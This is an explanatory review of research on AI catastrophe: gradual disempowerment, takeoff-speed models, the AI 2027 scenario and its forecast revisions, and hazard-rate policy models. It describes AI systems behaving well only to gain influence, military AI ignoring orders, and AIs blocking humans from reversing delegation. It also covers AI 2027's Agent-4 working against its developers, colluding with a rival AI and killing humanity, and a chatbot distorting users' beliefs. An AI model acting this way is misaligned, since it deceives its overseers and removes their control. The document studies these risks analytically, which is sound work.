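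Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, start from the same uncertainty as the 2024 assessment but respond to it differently. Because nobody can know what path AI will take, they want national security leaders to prepare now for disruptive events that could come within the decade. This is still planning under deep uncertainty, but it covers more of the extreme futures. By 2026 RAND was running exercises on how officials might respond the day after AGI arrives. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on one about AI and biological threats, and propose better disease surveillance and closer tracking of how advanced AI spreads. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, list loss of human control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

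Other RAND work remains closer to the amplifier view. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects a future of "normal AI accidents", the kind of failure that Perrow thought inevitable in complex systems. He concentrates on outcomes between the extremes of extinction and great abundance. Each accident might cost millions to billions of dollars, well below the level of a national or global catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of what AI contributes to the economy.

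Jackson argues that a country which recovers well from such accidents could eventually overtake one that built advanced AI first. This gives governments a competitive reason to invest in safety, which may persuade officials who find extinction too speculative. The argument applies only to accidents that people can recover from, which excludes Bostrom's fast takeoff and any permanent loss of control.

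The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, mostly treats AI as an amplifier of existing dangers. Its briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), describes AI as worsening cyberattacks, media manipulation and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, among other dangers. It also mentions new problems that AI creates. The companion publication, *Converging Risks* (2026), comes from a project led by Yong-Bee Lim, the federation's associate director for global risk. The Future of Life Institute funded it but did not necessarily endorse its views. The amplifier argument suits a briefing for policymakers because an official who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still accept that AI makes cyberattacks worse.

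### What the government did with the assessment

The assessment became public about ten months after the Act's deadline. In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke praised it and thought it was better insulated from political influence than the government's climate assessments. He focused mainly on its finding that climate change is not an existential risk, and said little about AI.

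The Act also requires the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to the government's emergency plans. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and the department must report to Congress within a year after that. It is unclear from the public record whether the agencies have done any of this.

The strategy would help with only some AI catastrophes. It must provide for people's basic needs on the assumption that infrastructure has failed, local governments can barely function and the armed forces are busy elsewhere. That would be useful after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but it would help little if the emergency were an AI system that people could no longer switch off.

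Willis and colleagues called President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI a step towards safer development, partly because it made developers share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than three months after RAND published the assessment.

Pielke recommended updating the assessment every year or two. Under the Act, the next one is not due until the end of 2033.

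## Gradual disempowerment: catastrophe without a fast takeoff

A separate literature examines the "slow-moving catastrophe" that Boudreaux described at RAND's panel. In these analyses, people lose control of their societies by handing work and decisions to AI one step at a time, usually with a sensible reason for each step. AI does not have to improve suddenly or amplify a war or pandemic for this to happen.

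### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two AI failures that he thought more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Both worried him even if people had several years to adapt.

Paul Christiano called one of his AI catastrophe scenarios "going out with a whimper". In it, machine learning improves our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure faster than our ability to pursue the goals that matter. A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly score the answer. Similarly, police forces could drive down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies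 could raise profits by manipulating their customers.

People would notice some of this and choose better measures. Eventually, Christiano argued, the system would become too complex for them to repair, so they would leave the repairs to machines that also pursue whatever is easy to measure. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

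The other failure, "going out with a bang", comes from the way developers train AI. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to gain more of it. Such systems would be useful and harmless as long as good behaviour increased their influence. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures in automated systems, at a time when people depended on them too heavily to recover. Christiano also imagined a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

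Of the two failures, only the bang requires AI systems that seek power. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. The bang resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that many systems turn on people at about the same time. Both failures occur after people have deployed AI widely. If takeoff were fast enough, Christiano expected the same problems to arise inside a single AI lab, which is closer to the picture he had rejected.

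### Why institutions serve people at all

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which develops something like Christiano's "whimper" scenario into a theory of whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and participation. AI could remove that need without anyone intending harm.

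Companies pay workers because they need them, and workers influence what companies make by spending their wages. Once AI can do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Wages fall, so a smaller share of spending reflects what ordinary people want. People also drop out of investment and purchasing decisions, because waiting for a person slows everything down.

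Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear. AI systems that write, recommend content and keep people company could spread ideas that harm people, and those ideas would no longer die out for lack of healthy, productive believers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who loses their cooperation can't govern for long, partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automating government offices and security forces would remove this limit on rulers' power, even if the country kept holding elections.

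Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, which cuts wages further. A culture that AI largely produces may make the handover to AI seem normal or even admirable, so fewer people vote against it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point because it shapes the values people bring to politics and the economy. That would make media and recommendation systems the first place to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues describe each system as influencing the others, in which case protecting only one may not be enough.

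"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that humanity's loss of influence would be global and permanent. It could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that a system giving no weight to their welfare would use for something else. The paper also argues that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, because an obedient AI would still help a company replace its staff if asked.

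*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence and any realistic way to get it back. A society that let AI run its economy but could still take back control would not have suffered this catastrophe.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

An invented example shows how the incentives could change. A treasury collects 100 units a year in tax from workers and AI companies. It can spend 10 on either a health and training programme, which would raise workers' tax payments by 15%, or a power station, which would raise the AI companies' payments by 15%.

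| | Revenue from workers | Revenue from AI companies | Net return on health and training | Net return on power station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | +2 | −7 |
| After automation | 10 | 90 | −8.5 | +3.5 |

A finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund the health programme before automation and the power station afterwards. Workers also lose bargaining power. A month-long general strike that stopped all their tax payments would cost the treasury 6.7 units before automation but only 0.8 afterwards. The losses then compound, because sicker and less skilled workers are easier to replace, and AI companies that pay 90% of the budget can demand favours by threatening to leave.

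The government could still pay for the programme, and voters could still insist on it, but automation has removed one of the government's reasons to listen to them. Oil states offer some evidence of how much that reason mattered. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI taxes to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have less incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

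*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives more hopeful cases. Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi all turned concentrated income into public wealth, which required a state with lasting institutions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that governments should settle who has a claim on AI income before it arrives. Abu Dhabi's citizens live well but have little say in how they are governed, so sharing the income from AI would not be enough to preserve people's influence.

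### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that would cause extinction or unrecoverable decline, as in Bostrom's account. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Much of this fits RAND's view of AI as an amplifier, but she adds that harms usually treated as ethical issues,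 such as surveillance and manipulation, could determine whether society survives the blackout.

Decisive and accumulative risks would need different kinds of monitoring. For decisive risk, a monitor would concentrate on the few developers building the most advanced systems, and one alarming result could be enough to act on. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed for this risk to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, many separate bodies would each have to watch a sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

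In the accumulative case, no single measurement of a society's resilience would be alarming, and Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries between crises. Suppose each crisis destroys 5% of a society's resilience and each recovery adds back 3% of what is left. The net loss per crisis is only about 2%, but after 30 crises almost half the resilience is gone. An observer who compared each recovery only with the previous one would see little to worry about. To recognize the danger, the observer would have to compare recoveries over a longer period and also know how much resilience the society needed.

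Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, but the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear might never show up in statistics on deaths or income. Detecting it would require some measure of people's influence. Chin, whose flowcharts include gradual loss of control, finds no single responsible system or defining event to watch for, and so places most of the safeguards late in the process, where governments manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people can still meet their needs.

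### Would people let it happen?

Davidson, who wrote the takeoff speeds report, doubts that all humans would lose power if AI were aligned. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that people who lost their wages could still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of capital, and if they earned something, governments could take more than half of it in tax. Davidson accepts that wealth and power might end up with very few people, but considers that a different danger. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment had been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

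Supporters of the thesis reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. That is already true today, but a worker who loses their savings can find another job, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments can't. Formal authority can also outlast real control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example supports the thesis only in part, because English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I, for instance, lost a civil war and was executed.

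Ownership of a country's capital can also shift abroad over time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that pays a foreign company for AI. When the government leaves these payments untaxed, 13.1% of the country's output goes abroad, and the foreign owners reinvest the money until they hold 69% of its capital. These figures are averages over five simulation runs and depend on an assumed profit margin, so they illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast an outcome. A levy on digital services raised the most revenue, but a withholding tax that the government paid back to residents slowed the shift in ownership the most. The foreign owners in the model are people, which supports Davidson's view that concentrated power is the more likely result.

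Votes have a similar weakness, because a parliament can keep all its legal powers while AI systems draft the laws and select the options that members see. The vote itself may also be at risk, since the LEAP panel forecasts that rapid AI progress would make democratic backsliding more likely.

Davidson also asks why the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves be sidelined. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders, who are few enough to make a deal. Supporters of Kulveit and colleagues answer that a ministry's AI may serve the ministry rather than the minister, and that a leader who understood the warning might still accept losing control later in return for decades of wealth. Davidson sketches his own version, in which about 20 companies compete and people choose assistants that flatter them and play down the danger. He found it more convincing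 than he had expected. His objection works best for the people at the top and offers much less reassurance to everyone else, who would lose their influence in either case.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat the public as passive, include only feedback loops that make things worse, and assume that AI spreads fairly evenly through the world. Jedlička expects people to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths. His "social singularity" is an upheaval that people cause because they expect superintelligence, possibly before it exists.

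This is a serious gap in the gradual accounts, though resistance may not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will no longer need workers. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, when the harm is still hard to see.

### Would something faster come first?

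Another objection is that a sudden catastrophe would happen before a slow one had time to finish. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* agrees that other failures could come "earlier, faster and more dramatically", but treats gradual disempowerment as a major danger for any world that survives them. If gradual disempowerment takes 30 years and the chance of a sudden AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the world has a 74% chance of avoiding a sudden catastrophe for that long. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 4%.

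Because gradual disempowerment is slower, Davidson would leave most of the work on it until later. Once it starts, he expects people to understand it much better and to have more capable AI to help them. His approach assumes that people can still reverse course by then. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Nearly everyone doing anything there would be an AI that did not want the change rolled back, and together these AIs could prevent it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related problem for armed forces, where the loss of control may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority.

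### Attempts to measure it

The theory of gradual disempowerment is hard to prove wrong because it predicts prosperity, working elections and no clear warning. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that the argument also assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the conclusions that depend on it need to be re-examined. In 2026 researchers published several attempts to measure or model the loss of human influence.

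*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. It examines decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would end that power. The report's three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

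In a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote. If AI systems hold two of the seats, they still need at least one person's support, while the three people can win by themselves. If AI systems gain a third seat, they can win every vote without human support, and the two remaining people can no longer win without AI support. People lose control only with the third replacement, even though it looks much like the first two.

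AI can also reduce people's power by shrinking the number of human decision-makers or by controlling which options reach them. In the end state Moon and Boudreaux describe, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would fit that description too, so a monitor would have to check who is in the coalition to distinguish the danger Davidson describes from the one Kulveit describes. The report recommends minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government and the military, and regular tests of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making.

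*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a measure for one person with an AI adviser. It subtracts what the person can expect to achieve with the adviser from what they could have achieved alone:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

Both values are measured against the person's original goals. Someone who could have secured 10 units alone but can expect only 7 with the adviser scores 3. The model leaves out cases in which the adviser changes what the person wants, and those are central to the argument about culture.

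Other models deal with how losses build up. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates governments that keep responding to visible crises while neglecting slower losses in the economy, politics and culture. Because the simulation assumes that these losses reinforce one another, it can show that the scenario is consistent but not that it is likely. MIT describes an economic model in which AI gives people such good answers that they stop learning for themselves, and the stock of public knowledge shrinks. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good.

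*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest set of real data, 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Their ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

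Severe potential to distort users' beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%. Moderate or severe potential for any of the problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

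In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more positively than average, which is some evidence against the hope that people will choose advisers who tell them uncomfortable truths. A company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

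These figures measure what happens to individuals in single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with institutions. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, and the Claude study suggests a link between the individual and institutional effects. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working without AI. If the human members mostly relay what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting their values while they still hold the jobs. To test that, researchers would need to track decisions at the same companies and government offices for years.

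## AI 2027 and the models that put numbers on takeoff

Something faster could happen before a slow loss of control runs its course, depending largely on how much AI can speed up its own development. Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as effort divided by difficulty but measured neither. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to estimate both. Their estimates now feed into proposals for how quickly governments should let AI companies advance, though many of the inputs are still educated guesses.

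### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report ties AI ability to effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same performance from half the chips doubles effective compute without any new hardware. In his summary of the report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, ability rises continuously as effective compute grows, so the framework makes a sudden jump unlikely.

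Davidson used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much effective compute developers would need to train AI that could do every cognitive task, and how much less they would need for AI that could do 20% of them. His capability measure defines takeoff as the time it takes to go from the lower amount to the higher one.

A feedback loop shortens that time. Useful AI attracts investment, which buys more chips. AI also takes over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so these improve faster, and the next system can take over more of the work. But each improvement needs more research than the last, and the tasks that AI can't yet do slow progress on the rest.

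Suppose the gap is ten-thousandfold, or about 13 doublings of effective compute. If every doubling takes six months, takeoff lasts 6.6 years. If AI's help makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, it lasts 3.8 years. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay on Davidson's report, his own median was about three years, and clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group, reports that the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations did not change, so the shift of about a decade shows how much the forecast depends on its input data.

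### When software alone could explode

Davidson's loop includes chip factories, which take years to build. A faster loop could run on existing chips. AIs doing research would make software more efficient, the same chips could then run more of these AIs, and they would improve the software again.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. The loop speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Efficiency *S* grows with cumulative effort *E* as *S* = *E*^*r*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research per month is proportional to *S*.

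If *r* = 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double efficiency. The next doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much new research as the last. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. If *r* = 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in every case.

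| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated *r* at roughly 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes both progress that slows down and an intelligence explosion. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

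The strongest reason to expect less is that AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips makes research only 41% faster, because they have to wait for computing time, the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to 2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency then takes 26% longer than the last. The forecast therefore depends on how far clever ideas can substitute for experiments, and there is much less data on that than on the past efficiency of software.

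*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, examines what follows if the loop does accelerate. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, the 80 months from the discovery of nuclear fission to the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to eight, and governments would have to deal with several such inventions at once.

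MacAskill and Moorhouse base this on more than software. They estimate that AI's total research effort is growing more than twentyfold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers, so AI would soon account for most research effort even if its growth slowed a great deal. They also argue that even if AI were aligned, people would still have to make decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the moral status of digital minds, some of them before a superintelligence was available to give advice. The weak point in their argument is the step from research effort to technology. Running a drug trial or building a power station takes time however much research is done, so a century's worth of ideas could arrive long before the products based on them.

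### The story and its arithmetic

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project turned this kind of model into a narrative. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. The company focuses on building AI that can do AI research, and each generation of AI helps build the next. China steals one of OpenBrain's models.

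A forecast that accompanied the story gives four milestones. The speed-up is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. The last column is the forecasters' central guess at how long people without AI would need to reach each milestone from the previous one.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up | Human-only research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | – |
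| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 19 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | 95 years |

The story thus fits 118 years of human research into less than a year. If the speed-up climbs smoothly from *a* to *b* while AI does *W* years' worth of human research, that stage takes

*W* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years

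The three stages would take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, which roughly matches the dates in the story. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the same research would take more than four years. Nobody has observed a 25-fold speed-up, let alone a 2,000-fold one, so the length of this takeoff depends almost entirely on numbers the forecasters had to guess.

In October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it out of fear of China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese systems strike a deal, and in 2030 the combined AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee takes Agent-4 out of service, the government combines the country's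 computing power in one project, and researchers return to models whose reasoning people can read. They eventually build a superintelligence that follows orders, and a handful of people control it.

The race ending of AI 2027 is close to the catastrophe Bostrom described, but it includes dates, and the people in it see the warning signs and carry on. AI 2027 reached a much larger audience than most forecasts do. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

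Many of those readers took AI 2027 as a prediction that the world would end on the scenario's timeline. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five authors, says that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true but gives people specific hypotheses to test. The scenario's timing was near Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, though the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for a takeoff. These views are compatible because a long tail of late dates can put a forecast's median well after its most likely year.

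### How the forecast changed

The timelines model behind the story used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months, and the forecasters extrapolated this trend to the point where AI could replace OpenBrain's programmers.

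In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of that extrapolation. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, because the doubling times add up to that total. The date is nearly the same whether today's AI can manage an hour of work or only a second, so it came much more from the assumed shape of the curve than from METR's data.

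The AI Futures Project's defence is that some such curve must eventually be right, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length effectively has an infinite horizon. That is a fair argument for acceleration at some point, but it does not show that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

By December 2025 the group had rebuilt the model and found errors in the old version. With every input at its median, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much intermediate systems would help. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiments, and other new estimates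 each added roughly a year.

The rebuilt model also gives a slower takeoff. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because coding is no longer the bottleneck once AI has automated it. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, much like the bottom row of the table for *r*. In 38% of simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The group didn't fully trust these results, and after adjusting for factors the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of full coding automation and a 30% chance that it would arrive within one.

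The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the forecasts earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its programmers than give it up. In August 2026 the group compared events with the original story and found that they were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. It counted the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, as a success, but acknowledged that it had wrongly predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI companies into one national effort by then.

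The August update also introduced a simpler method, which extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled their speed, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up factor of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Starting from a present factor of 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest possible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

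These forecasts now assume that only technical limits slow development, so a slowdown caused by government intervention would not prove them wrong. The rebuilt model moved the group's date three to five years later, and Kokotajlo's median then moved about a year and a half earlier. Both shifts are longer than the entire takeoff in the story, which lasted less than a year. Corrections to the model caused more of the 2025 shift than new evidence about AI did. A blogger did much of the work of testing the model in his spare time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential takeoff models as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

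### A takeoff of 18 months and a 75% risk

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is explicitly a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040; without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

A month later the AI Futures Project gave its best-known risk figures in a separate policy proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. The group chose the numbers "for the sake of example" and wrote that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the example, outside assessors judge that takeoff at full speed, from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, would last 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. With a safety-case regime, in which a company has to satisfy the assessors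 that its risk is below a limit, the chance falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

The example assumes three leading companies and a risk limit of about 1% per company per month. The group calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation rule of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At 1% each per month, three companies would reach a total risk of 42% after 18 months, close to the group's 40%, but 59% after 30 months. A regime that slowed takeoff by a year would need a lower monthly limit to keep the total risk the same.

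### Gan's hazard-rate models

Late in 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built several mathematical models on this example. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the danger by its hazard rate, here the chance of a catastrophe each month if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

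*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A 75% risk leaves a one in four chance of getting through safely, so the cumulative hazard *H* satisfies e^(−*H*) = 1/4, which gives *H* = ln 4, or about 1.386. A cumulative hazard can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. Spread evenly over 18 months, this hazard would be 7.7% a month. The 40% risk under a safety-case regime corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, so the regime removes almost two thirds of the hazard.

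In Gan's model, AI makes the second half of its climb in capability in the last three months, and he assumes that this half carries three quarters of the hazard. The risk is therefore 29% over the first 15 months and 65% over the final three for anyone who survives that long.

The hazard has two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard, but it still reduces the total hazard if safety researchers use the extra months well, because what they learn scales down both kinds of hazard for every later model.

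Delay is more useful when computing power is growing. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it has four times as much after a year. A company that spent that year on safety could then follow its original capability research schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for more safety work. In one version of this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes in the central case, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

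Competition pushes companies to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each gain from finishing first but bear only part of the risk they create. When they race, they finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months with a 4.1% risk.

Rival countries complicate this further. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a monthly risk ceiling that binds only the leading country raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at high levels of capability and gives a less careful rival time to catch up. A joint pause does far better, but it becomes harder to police because computing power keeps growing while both sides wait. The time a cheating rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after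 two years. In Gan's example, neither country would find the agreement worth its monitoring costs after about month 19, whereas the pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years.

None of these results is evidence that the risk is 75%, 8% or 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% from the worked example and calls them scenario targets. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reproduce the fall from 75% to 40%. The model's finding that extra time for safety research greatly reduces the risk therefore comes partly from the AI Futures Project's own opinion, which Gan built into the model.

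The models are more useful for checking which conclusions hold when the inputs change. When Gan doubled the length of takeoff to 36 months, the last date at which the agreement held changed only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but the risk remaining after a three-year joint pause rose from 2.3% to 10.3%. A negotiator could reasonably take the first result seriously but should give the second very little weight, because it depends heavily on the assumed length of takeoff.

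### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All these models depend on an estimate of how much AI already accelerates AI research, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Opinion was split before that. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, says some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

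Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast on average, up from 1.25 times in a smaller survey seven months earlier. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project, which collected these figures, suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed-up. Even a true fourfold speed-up in coding would make research only 1.6 times as fast if coding were half the work and the rest went no faster.

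Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

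A month later the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

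The two accounts are compatible, because AI could be doing a large share of the research while progress stays steady if improvements are getting harder to find at about the same rate. Davidson's model would predict this before full automation. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, whereas the November remark came in an interview about a run of product launches. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

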